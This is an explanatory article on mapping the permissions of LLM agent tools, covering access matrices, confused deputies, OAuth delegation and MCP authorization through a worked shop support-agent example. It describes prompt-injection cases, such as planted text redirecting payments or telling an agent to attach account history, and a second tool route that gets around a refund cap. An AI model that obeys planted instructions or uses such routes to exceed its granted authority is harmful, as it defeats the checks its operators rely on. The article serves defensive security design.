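# Permission maps for the tools of LLM agents

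## What a permission map records, and the ideas behind it

A permission map is a written table of every operation that an LLM agent can cause. An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it may ask to have run, such as issuing a refund or sending an HTTP request (a message of the type that browsers and web services exchange). For each operation, the map lists the resource it affects, the party who authorizes it, the limits on it, and the component that can stop it. If an agent can reach the same operation in two ways, the map has two entries for it.

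A list of the agent's tools is a poor substitute for this table, because what a tool can do depends on the accounts and keys it uses. Consumers now face the same problem as companies. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots, a line of personal agents, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

### How a tool call reaches a service

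A language model produces text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request with the tool's name and some arguments, such as a refund of $30 on order 1042. The request does not move any money by itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, either runs a function of its own or forwards the request to another program. That program contacts the service where the orders are stored and presents a credential, which is a token, key or password that the service accepts as proof of authority. The service changes the record and returns a result, which the harness places in the model's next input.

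The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools on servers, specifies the middle part of this path. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that coordinates the model and creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. When the model initiates an action, a client sends the request to its server and returns the answer to the host. The host and clients together make up the harness. The full conversation stays with the host, so a server deciding on a refund normally receives the tool's name and arguments but not the customer's complaint.

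The model supplies little of the message in a sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. An application calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The rest of the message is the protocol version, the type of request, and the application's name and version, all of which the harness can fill in by itself.

The credential is supplied separately. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client makes its requests with an access token on behalf of the resource's owner. The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids a server from passing that token to another service, so the server needs a different credential for any further service it uses. Under the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), programs that communicate with the client over a local connection should take credentials from their environment, and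 the whole authorization scheme is optional. Consumer products can also keep credentials separate from the model. Dots sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model does not see, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

"The agent issued a refund" is therefore shorthand for two events. The model proposed the refund, and other software carried it out with a credential that the model may never have seen. Because the second event moves the money, a permission map has to track that one.

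### The support agent and its map

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers in a chat window. The agent has two tools.

The refund tool takes an order number and an amount. Its code rejects any amount above $100 and any order that does not belong to the customer signed in to the chat. The harness supplies the customer's identity from the login, so the model cannot choose it. The tool contacts the shop's order service with a credential that works only for refunds.

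The second tool is a general HTTP tool that sends a request with given content to a given address. The shop added it for odd jobs, such as looking up stock or tracking a parcel. For calls to the shop's internal services, the harness attaches the shop's own backend credential, the one its website uses. The order service accepts that credential for everything the website does, including refunds of any size on any order.

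Each row in this agent's map describes one route to an operation. An operation is an effect on a resource, named independently of the tool that causes it, so "refund an order" is one operation whichever tool the agent uses. A route is one complete way to carry out an operation, made up of a tool, a credential, an interface and the checks on the way. Each row has four main columns. The resource is what the operation reads or changes. The caller is the person, agent or service on whose authority somebody requests the operation (a "principal" in the security literature). The permitted action is what the components on that route let the caller do. The enforcement point is the component that can stop the operation before it takes effect.

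| Operation and route | Resource | Caller | Permitted action | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an order, through the refund tool | Orders of the signed-in customer | The signed-in customer | Refund up to $100 | The refund tool's code |
| Refund an order, through the HTTP tool | All orders in the shop | The shop's backend | Refund any amount | The order service, which accepts the backend credential for any refund |

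The second row follows from a credential and a reachable address, and nobody at the shop decided on it. It lets the agent get around the $100 cap. The agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can bring about through all its routes combined, is the ability to refund any amount on any order.

### The access matrix

Tables of this kind are more than fifty years old. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes an access matrix with a row for each domain and a column for each object. A domain is a context with its own powers, such as a running program or a user's session. An object is anything that needs protection. The cell A[d, x] lists the ways domain d may access object x. In Lampson's example, domain 1 has "owner", "read" and "write" access to a file, and has given "read" access to two other domains. Most cells in a real system are empty, so Lampson also considered storing the matrix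 as a list of (domain, object, attributes) triples. The map's caller, resource and permitted action columns correspond to the three parts of each triple.

The matrix has only one cell for the support agent's access to orders. That cell could hold "refund up to $100", which is what the shop intended, or "refund any amount", which is what the agent can actually do. Neither entry shows which tool and credential the agent would use to make the refund, or where a check could stop it.

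The matrix can record the routes, but only indirectly. Domains can be objects too, and some domains in Lampson's example have "call" access to another. One could treat each tool as a domain, give the agent "call" access to both, and write a different refund limit in each tool's row. A reader would then have to piece the routes together from several cells. The matrix still wouldn't record where the check happens. Lampson describes one check in prose. When a domain tries to read a file, the file-handling program looks up the cell and refuses if "read" is absent. This protects the file only as long as every read goes through that program. No cell records whether it does, which is what one most needs to know when an agent has tools from several suppliers.

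Miller, Yee and Shapiro raised a different complaint in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). Lampson had supplied rules for how entries may change, but people remember and teach only the matrix, a static picture of who has access at one moment. The complaint also applies to permission maps, which go out of date as soon as someone changes a credential.

### Reference monitors, complete mediation and least privilege

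A year after Lampson's paper, a panel working for the US Air Force set out the idea of a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). A reference monitor compares every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

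The panel showed how hard Anderson's requirements are to meet, using a computer of the day, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even while doing work for the user, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. The panel did think a secure query system was feasible on existing machines if, among other conditions, users had only the query facilities and could not write their own programs. In a permission map, the enforcement point on each route is the candidate for the reference monitor, and Anderson's requirements are a fair test of it.

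The second requirement became a general principle, complete mediation, in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. Any shortcut that relies on the remembered result of an earlier check is suspect. Complete mediation is why the map needs a row for each route. The refund tool checks every refund that passes through it, but the shop still lacks complete mediation of refunds because they can also be made by a route that isn't checked.

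Ordinary use will not reveal such a gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal users do not try improper paths. The support agent could issue a thousand refunds under $100 without anyone learning that a larger one would have gone through. They also considered how to check whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access a certain file. One must look up O'Hara's access to the file, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. "Edit the refund limit" therefore belongs in the shop's map alongside the refund.

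Least privilege, another of the eight, means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. For example, a tool that looks up stock and parcels does not need a credential that can issue refunds.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that both principles are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A user typically states a goal, and the agent picks the concrete operations as it gathers information. Two plans for the same goal can call for different permissions, so what the job requires isn't fixed in advance. A single action can also set off effects in several services, each of which would need its own check. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation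 is a reason to look closely at that part of the design.

### Confused deputies and ambient authority

The idea for the caller column comes mostly from an incident with a compiler, which Hardy told as a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The compiler ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. It also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company had given it a licence to write files there. The billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing information was lost.

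Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company added the licence. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. The support agent could easily become one even though the refund tool's code has no bug, because the agent takes requests from customers and acts with the shop's authority through the HTTP tool.

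Such accidents are easy under what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without choosing a credential to present. The shop's HTTP tool works the same way. The model writes an address and the harness attaches the backend credential, without anyone choosing that credential for that particular request.

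Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not have mixed them up. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access control lists are fundamentally different, although on the access matrix they look like just the rows and the columns, respectively.

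### Identity, permission and the presence of a tool

Someone filling in the map can easily mistake proof of identity for permission. Saltzer and Schroeder define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to something. Lampson illustrates authentication with a process named 6389 that sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the process's name to the front, so the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot forge the first number. That number identifies the sender, but the receiver still has to decide whether to comply.

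MCP deployments that use the authorization scheme divide this work between two parties. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, an authorization server issues the token, and the MCP server then validates it, checks that it is the token's intended recipient, and enforces both the token's scopes (the limits attached to it) and its own local policy. A server could validate every token correctly and still fail to enforce the scopes and policy. The shop's order service authenticates the backend credential correctly every time, but the credential shows only that the request comes from the shop and contains no information about the customer in the chat.

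Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is permitted to do, so the presence of a tool does not imply permission to use it. When an MCP server "declares capabilities", it lists the features it supports, which are unrelated to capabilities in Hardy's sense. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which to call, and recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny a call.

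In the shop, the actions the agent can propose differ from those the software will accept. The agent can propose a $500 refund through the refund tool, but the tool's code will reject it. If the shop removed the refund tool, the order service would still accept refunds sent with the backend credential.

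## How to write one row of the map

A row is good enough if someone who has never seen the system can use it to predict whether a request will succeed. For example, to predict whether a customer can get an $80 refund on order 1042, which they placed, a reader needs to know the operation, the resource, the caller, the credential, the permitted action with its conditions, and the enforcement point. The reader also needs some evidence that the enforcement works. The shop's first draft left out the credential and the evidence.

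### The operation

A good entry is a verb with an object, such as "refund an order" or "change a delivery address". "API access" is too broad to be useful, because an API (the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs) may cover hundreds of operations.

The service's own documentation is often the best place to find the permissions a tool needs. The payments company Stripe publishes an *API permissions reference*, a table of the requests it accepts and the permission each one needs. It has separate entries for activating a gift card, reloading it, cashing it out and checking its balance. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes similar tables for its services and classifies each action as List, Read, Write, Permissions management or Tagging. A single AWS operation can require authorization for several actions, some of them in other services.

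A request's HTTP method is only a rough guide to its effect. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* advises developers to treat GET requests as reads and POST requests as writes. But previewing an invoice is a POST request that needs only read permission, while checking a gift card's balance, also a POST request, needs write permission.

Reads need their own rows, though people tend to leave them out because a read changes nothing in the shop's database. The data a read returns enters the model's input, and the model can then repeat it to a customer or put it into a later tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege to the data a tool returns, as well as to the choice of tools and arguments, and calls for redacting sensitive fields. A row for a read should list the fields that reach the model, because "read an order" could mean reading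 its delivery date or reading the customer's home address and phone number.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

The list of tools is the easiest place to start, and some published policies go no further. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) includes a table of security labels for each tool. The table gives the same labels to depositing money at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, withdrawing it, and sharing a password from a password manager. It has only one row for a terminal tool, which can run any command. Such labels may be enough for broad rules about sensitive tools, but they don't show what the terminal can do to a customer's order.

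AWS has a similar scheme for its AgentCore Gateway, a server that checks and forwards tool calls. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, and the resource in every policy must be the gateway. An order therefore appears only as a number in the tool's arguments. An ordinary policy can compare that number with other arguments or with details in the user's token, but it can't look up who placed the order.

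That design would make a poor map, though it is reasonable for a component that sees only tool calls. Someone asking who can refund order 1042 would find an entry for the refund tool and, elsewhere, an HTTP tool entry that doesn't mention orders. If the operation and resource come first, the two routes to a refund sit next to each other and the difference in their limits is obvious. The tool's name still belongs in the row, as part of the route.

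### The resource and its granularity

A good resource entry specifies exactly what the operation can reach, for example "orders whose customer number matches the login". Entries such as "customer data" and "the database" are too vague to test.

AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an access control framework for agents, offers a systematic way to name resources. Each application arranges its resources as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and also covers everything below that place. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January of every year.

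When an agent calls the application's API, a function written by the application's developers takes the call's name and arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A lets the call through only if the user has already granted all of them. For an agent that uses a browser, a configuration file links parts of each web page to the same resources and actions. AC4A covers up the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page.

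A single permission to read June therefore applies to both the API and the website. Sharma and Grossman contrast this with systems that restrict the arguments of tools, where each tool needs its own rule. This is also the main reason to organize a permission map by resource, because the shop cares what happens to its orders, whichever tool is used.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations. In the first, an agent could play tic-tac-toe but could not view the game history without a read permission or delete a game without a write permission. The second was a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June 2026 in the calendar, the agent could see June but not July, and could not add an event on June 29. It could book flight DL 1847 only after the user allowed that booking, and it still could not read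 the credit card. The browser agent met the same limits. They triggered the forbidden requests by hand and did not measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks, so the demonstrations show only that the scheme can work on real applications.

AC4A's weak point is the function that translates calls into permissions, because AC4A cannot check whether the translation is right. The sample function for a calendar treats a call as a read unless its name contains a word such as "create", "add", "update" or "edit", so a call named "delete_event" would count as a read. Someone writing a permission map can make the same mistake by relying on a request's name instead of finding out what it does.

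AC4A lets the application decide how detailed its permissions are. A request for events from January 1 to February 15, 2026 covers 46 days. The application can require permission for exactly those days, or round up to two whole months, which is 59 days. Rounding up makes the permissions simpler, but the user must then grant access to 13 days that the task doesn't need.

A workable rule is to split a row when its cases need different entries in another column, and to merge rows that would be identical. The shop's map doesn't need a row for each order, because all of a customer's orders get the same treatment. It needs separate rows for refunding an order and changing its delivery address if different components check them. An amount limit doesn't require a split because it can go in the conditions. AC4A doesn't support such conditions yet, so allowing only checkouts below $200 would require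 a separate resource type for them.

Sometimes two names refer to overlapping things. In AC4A's credit card example, an agent can reach the same transaction by its month or as one of the five most recent. An application may treat these as unrelated, which is safe because AC4A will then refuse more requests. A map's author should instead assume that two entries cover the same record whenever they might, because otherwise a reader may mistake a limit on one entry for a limit on the record.

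### The caller and the credential

The caller entry should identify who is making the request and how the enforcing component identifies them. A good entry is "The customer signed in to the chat, identified by the login". "Admin" is useless because it describes a level of power that many people and programs may share. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example policy in the Cedar policy language allows refunds only when the username in the caller's token is "John". If one agent hands a task to another, the caller is still the party whose authority the component checks.

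The credential needs its own column because it may carry far more authority than the caller has, as happened with Hardy's compiler. A good entry gives the key's name, where the shop stores it and everything the service accepts it for, but never the key's value. "API key" alone doesn't tell the reader what the key permits. A Stripe secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. A restricted key has a setting of None, Read or Write for each resource, with None as the default, and Stripe recommends restricted keys especially for AI agents. A reader who sees "Stripe secret key" in this column can tell that Stripe itself will refuse almost nothing on that route.

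Even a restricted key can allow more than its tool is meant to do. In Stripe's table, a single permission covers both checking a gift card's balance and cashing the card out. A tool meant only for checking balances would therefore hold a key that can also cash out cards, and only the tool's code would keep the agent from doing so. Write permissions also include read permissions, so a key issued for making changes can also be used to read data.

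### The permitted action and its conditions

This column records what the software allows, which may differ from what someone intended. AWS's example policy is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its condition requires an amount below 500, so the software would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mismatch does little harm here, but the map should contain the condition from the code.

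Conditions on arguments matter most when an attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing text in the data an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, while a message from another source tells the agent to pay a different account. Both payments use the same tool and amount but have different recipients, so an allowlist that names only the payment tool permits both.

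ToolFence is a system that adds rules for the arguments. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. Each argument in a permitted call gets one of three rules:

- **Fixed:** the value must match the user's request or a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a declared source, such as the bill file, that the agent has read in the current session.
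- **Free:** the agent may choose any value, because the argument carries no authority.

Ordinary code then checks every call against the list, which also limits how many times the agent may make each call. If the user authorized one payment of $100 to BillPay, a second payment fails, and so does a payment of $100 to anyone else. When the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, an isolated model reviews the request and may add the call to the list.

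Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds.

The best evidence for argument conditions comes from a test of ToolFence with and without them. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, 45.4% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running Llama3.3-70B. ToolFence reduced this to 5.1%, but only to 24.0% without the argument checks. The checks barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed under attack (44.3% with them and 45.0% without).

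A list of tools can still look effective if most of the attacks in a test need an extra tool. Of the 629 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo, 524 need an extra tool, and only 85 need just the tools that the task already requires. A defense that only removed irrelevant tools cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-max to 1.5%, although it also cut task completion without attacks to 48.3%. But 42 of the 85 combinations that need no extra tool are in the banking tasks, where a changed argument can harm the user most.

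In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and added restrictions one at a time. Checking only the tool stopped 31 of the calls. Checking the source of the arguments stopped 23 more, checking the stage of the task stopped another 113, and limiting the number of uses stopped another 113. All 227 legitimate calls went through. The researchers had deliberately included repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage, so the counts reflect the makeup of the test and can't be used to rank the restrictions by importance.

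The five remaining calls all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number passed the check. ToolFence protects a user from other people's text, but the user of the shop's support agent is a customer, who may be the one trying to cheat. Fixing the refund amount to whatever the customer asked for would not protect the shop. The $100 cap works because the shop sets it. Similarly, a derived value is only as trustworthy as its source. If an attacker can edit the bill, the attacker's account number will pass the check.

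ToolFence did worst against long attacks that spread planted text over several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 76.3% to 82.1% without a defense. They succeeded partly because the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. All the models tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer agents. The argument check is ordinary code and doesn't depend on the agent's model.

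Commercial products offer similar conditions. A policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the same session within the past hour, which makes the recipient a derived argument. Other policies limit the number of transfers or their total value. These limits apply only within one session, and AWS warns that a caller who controls the session's ID can reset the count by starting a new session. The map entry should therefore include the scope, as in "three transfers in five minutes, per session".

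The shop's own cap has the same problem. The refund tool's code doesn't add up earlier refunds, so five refunds of $100 on the same order would all pass its check. The entry "up to $100" is therefore incomplete without "per call".

### The enforcement point and the evidence

A good entry in the enforcement column names a component and the comparison it makes, for example "the refund tool's code compares the amount with 100 before it contacts the order service". "The prompt forbids it" is not a useful entry, because an instruction in the prompt can only influence what the model proposes, and no component blocks the call if the model proposes it anyway. Under UT Austin's security guidance, application owners should document which functions and data each role can access, and then map those rules to the mechanisms that enforce them. If no mechanism enforces a rule, the entry should be "none".

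The evidence column records how someone confirmed that the check is there. The best entry is a dated record of a request that should have failed and did, with the credential used and the response. "Tested" is too vague, and a link to the documentation shows only how the component is supposed to behave. A sample test from AWS sends a refund request for 750 that the policy should deny. A request right at the limit reveals more. Under the $500 rule above, a refund of $750 would fail whether the code required "less than 500" or "at most 500", but a refund of exactly $500 would fail only under the first.

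Logs of normal use are weaker evidence. Stripe suggests comparing a key's request log with its permissions and removing those it never used. This is a good way to narrow a credential's access, but as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, normal use doesn't reveal a missing check.

### Unknown entries and the finished rows

Some cells will be impossible to fill in at first. The author should write "unknown" in them and assume that the agent can use the route until somebody shows that it can't. Readers can take a blank cell to mean that there is nothing to worry about, but in AWS's tables, an empty cell for the resource type means that a policy can't limit the action to particular resources.

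OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* that applications deny access by default. The author of a map can't assume that they do, and needs to find out whether each route is closed by default and record the answer in the map. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, but only if the request reaches Cedar. AC4A leaves any part of a web page visible if the configuration file doesn't mention it.

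The shop can now complete the rows for its refund tool. Before refunding an order, the tool has to read it to check that the logged-in customer placed it, so the tool's credential also covers looking up an order for a refund. After a refund, the tool returns the order record to the model, which uses it to tell the customer which items were refunded.

| Operation and route | Resource | Caller | Credential | Permitted action and conditions | Enforcement point | Evidence |
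|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order, through the refund tool | Records of the signed-in customer's orders | The signed-in customer, identified by the login | The refund credential, which the order service accepts only for refunds and the lookups they need | Receive the record after a refund. Fields returned: unknown, treated as all. Record returned after a rejected call: unknown, treated as yes | The refund tool's code, which compares the order's customer with the login | December 1, 2026: a call for another customer's order failed and returned no record. No test of the fields |
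| Refund an order, through the refund tool | The signed-in customer's orders | The signed-in customer, identified by the login | The same refund credential | Refund up to $100 per call. Customer: fixed by the login. Order: any of that customer's. Total per order: unknown, treated as unlimited | The refund tool's code, which checks the customer and the amount | December 1, 2026: $100 succeeded, $100.01 failed, and $10 on another customer's order failed. No test of repeated refunds |

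The unknown total is the most urgent gap. The order service may already block refunds beyond what the customer paid, which would limit the total to the price of the order. Staff could find out by placing a $150 test order and refunding $100 on it twice. If the second refund succeeds, the cap limits each refund but not the shop's total loss.

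## Whose authority a tool call uses

A service decides what to allow based on the credential it receives, so the caller in a row of the map may not be the person who typed the request. If the credential belongs to someone else, the service applies its owner's permissions.

Suppose the shop opens its support agent to staff so that they can look up orders and issue refunds by chat. Dana, a trainee, is allowed to see what an order contains and when it will arrive, but not the customer's home address. When she asks about order 1042, the harness could present the order service with Dana's credential, the credential of an account shared by everyone using the agent, or a credential that identifies the agent and names Dana.

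### The user's credential, a shared account or the agent's own identity

When the agent uses Dana's own credential, the order service treats the request as Dana's and withholds the address, as it would on the shop's website. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, because the service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. Dana gains no new access. The danger is that an outsider, such as a customer who plants instructions in an order note, could get the agent to do anything the user is allowed to do. That includes far more when the user is the shop's owner than when the user is a trainee.

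With a shared account, the order service receives the same account name whoever is asking. The account needs enough access for the most senior person who uses the agent, and everyone else can gain that access too. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of information security at the software company Immuta, says this makes incidents harder to investigate, because a log showing that a service account read sensitive data doesn't show who authorized it or why.

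When the agent has its own identity and acts for a named user such as Dana, the order service receives both names. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The service can apply both sets of permissions, but only if somebody has programmed it to. If it checks only the agent's name, Dana gets the same access as she would through a shared account, and if it checks only hers, the agent gets all of her access.

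| Credential presented | Caller entry in the map | Order service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own | Dana | Dana read order 1042 |
| Shared account | Anyone who can use the agent | support-agent read order 1042 |
| Agent's own identity, acting for Dana | Dana, through the support agent | support-agent read order 1042 for Dana |

### A trainee and a shared account

Suppose the shop chose the shared account. Some staff need addresses, so the account may read every field of every order. Dana uses the shop's website to request the address on an order and is refused. She then asks the agent, explaining that she has to check a label. The model proposes a lookup, and the harness attaches the shared credential. The order service checks that the account may read addresses and returns the whole record, and the agent gives Dana the address.

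The agent has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Dana's authority and the account's authority were both relevant, but the harness presented only the account's because it had no other. There was no prompt injection, and Dana may have meant no harm. The order service can't correct the mistake because the request doesn't show that Dana is involved.

The shop could make the lookup tool check Dana's permissions before it contacts the order service, much as the refund tool already checks the customer. That would protect calls made through the lookup tool, but the account would keep the same permissions everywhere else.

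Saved answers can leak in the same way. If a supervisor asks for the address first and the harness stores the reply, the harness might give Dana the stored copy without sending a new request to the order service. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, classifies such reuse as an authorization bug.

### The intersection rule

The remedy is to give the agent only the authority that the user, the agent, the task and the resource owner's policy all allow:

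**permitted authority = user ∩ agent ∩ task ∩ policy**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent may perform an operation only if the operation belongs to all four sets. In Silverlock's design, when a task starts, the system intersects a pre-approved task template with the authority of the person who started the task and of the agent, then applies the resource owner's policies. The agent can ask for less than this authority but never for more.

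Here is the calculation for a supervisor who asks the shop's agent to settle a complaint about order 1042:

| Source of the limit | Reading orders | Issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| User (the supervisor) | Any order | Any order, up to $500 |
| Agent | Any order | Any order, up to $100 |
| Task | Order 1042 | Order 1042 |
| Order service's policy | Any order | Orders less than 90 days old |
| **Permitted** | **Order 1042** | **Order 1042, up to $100, while it is less than 90 days old** |

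The credential determines which of these limits the order service can apply. With a shared account, the service can't tell which user is behind the request, so Dana, who may not issue refunds at all, could get one for $100. With the supervisor's own credential, the service would accept a $500 refund because it can't tell that an agent is making the request.

The rule works poorly when an agent serves several people at once. Silverlock gives the example of an agent in a team's chat channel, where Alice is allowed to see revenue data and Bob is not. The agent summarizes a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks a question. Answering from that source would leak the data. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see would prevent the leak but make the agent much less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem,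 and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy-violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

The test above also judges operations one at a time, so it can pass every read without accounting for what the reads reveal together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts may infer relationships that none of them discloses alone.

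### Credentials that last for one task

The user's and the agent's permissions change slowly, but the task changes with every job. A permanent key can't change with the task, so Silverlock proposes issuing a separate credential for each task, which expires by the time the task ends.

His example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. The system gives it a ten-minute limit and access to a payment processor's report, two ledgers, a vendor-support function and one fixed form of message to the finance team. After the agent fetches the report, and before the report reaches the model, the harness removes access to the processor and to vendor support. One ledger contains a planted note with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent's request to do this fails, although the original permissions included vendor support. A removed permission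 can return only in a newly authorized task.

Silverlock offers this as a worked example, without measurements, and concedes that such broad restrictions will also block harmless actions. The design suits a nightly job because the job's needs are the same each time. It is harder to apply to a support chat because, as Zhou and Zhang noted, nobody knows at the start which operations the customer's request will need. The shop could begin each chat with permission to read that customer's orders and start a separate task if a refund comes up.

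An expiry time only approximates the end of a task. If an agent is given ten minutes for a job and finishes in two, its token may remain valid for another eight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this authorization decay and suggests also limiting how many times the token can be used, or revoking it when the task ends.

### How OAuth expresses delegation

OAuth is a family of standards for giving software limited access to a service. An authorization server issues the software a token, so the software never needs the user's password.

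Token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues, can produce a token that names both Dana and the agent. The harness sends the authorization server Dana's token and another that identifies the agent, and states which service it wants to call and with what scopes. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and, if it agrees, returns a new token for that service. In one of the standard's examples the new token lasts one minute. For Dana's lookup, its main contents might be:

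```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "order-service",
  "scope": "orders.read"
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" (actor) claim identifies who is using that authority, and "aud" (audience) is the service that should accept the token. If the harness sends only Dana's token, the result is impersonation. Even if it also sends the actor's token, the authorization server may omit the actor from the token it issues. Whoever fills in the map should therefore check a real token before writing "acting for Dana".

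A scope such as "orders.read" is a plain label, so it is a clumsy way to express a $100 limit or a restriction to a single order. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured field called "authorization_details". Its main example authorizes a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The shop could use the same field to authorize a refund of up to $80 on order 1042.

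A permission map that copies this structure can grant more access than intended. A single entry that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, so an application that should only read contacts and write photos needs two entries.

Each API also defines what its own fields mean, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. An authorization server therefore needs rules written for each API to compute the intersection. The standard defines no metadata to describe each type of entry, so clients have to learn the details by separate agreement. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to look up these details.

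Most OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a client that can prove it holds a particular key. According to Silverlock, the proof covers the request's HTTP method and address but not its body or a tool's arguments. If a refund amount is in the body, changing it from $80 to $800 wouldn't invalidate the proof. The proof also doesn't help when the model has followed a planted instruction, because the harness that sends the request holds the right key. Silverlock therefore wants the harness to freeze the complete request, have it authorized, and send exactly that version.

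### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth and have changed often. Dhamsania (2026) traces the changes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. The launch version of November 2024 had no authorization rules, and the revision of July 28, 2026, the latest as of mid-November, still makes authorization optional.

When a deployment uses authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to specify which server it wants a token for, and the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. A token for the parcel-tracking server therefore won't work at the refund server. A server may not pass the client's token on to another service, so it needs a second token to call that service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the second token to come from that service's own authorization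 server.

The ban on passing tokens along doesn't determine whose authority the second token carries. A server could validate Dana's token correctly, contact the order service through a shared account, and still get her the address. The credential column should therefore describe the credential that the last service receives.

A client's authority can also grow during a session. If its token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should refuse the request and list the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a new token that includes both the old scopes and the missing ones. This spares users from granting everything at the start, but a client that gains a scope for one refund may keep it for the rest of the chat. Silverlock would allow such additions only within the limit fixed when the task began.

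Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can become confused deputies even while obtaining tokens. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy server that uses one fixed identity at an outside service for all its clients. Because the user has already consented to that identity, a malicious client may be able to get access without the user's agreement. The proxy must therefore ask the user for consent separately for each newly registered client.

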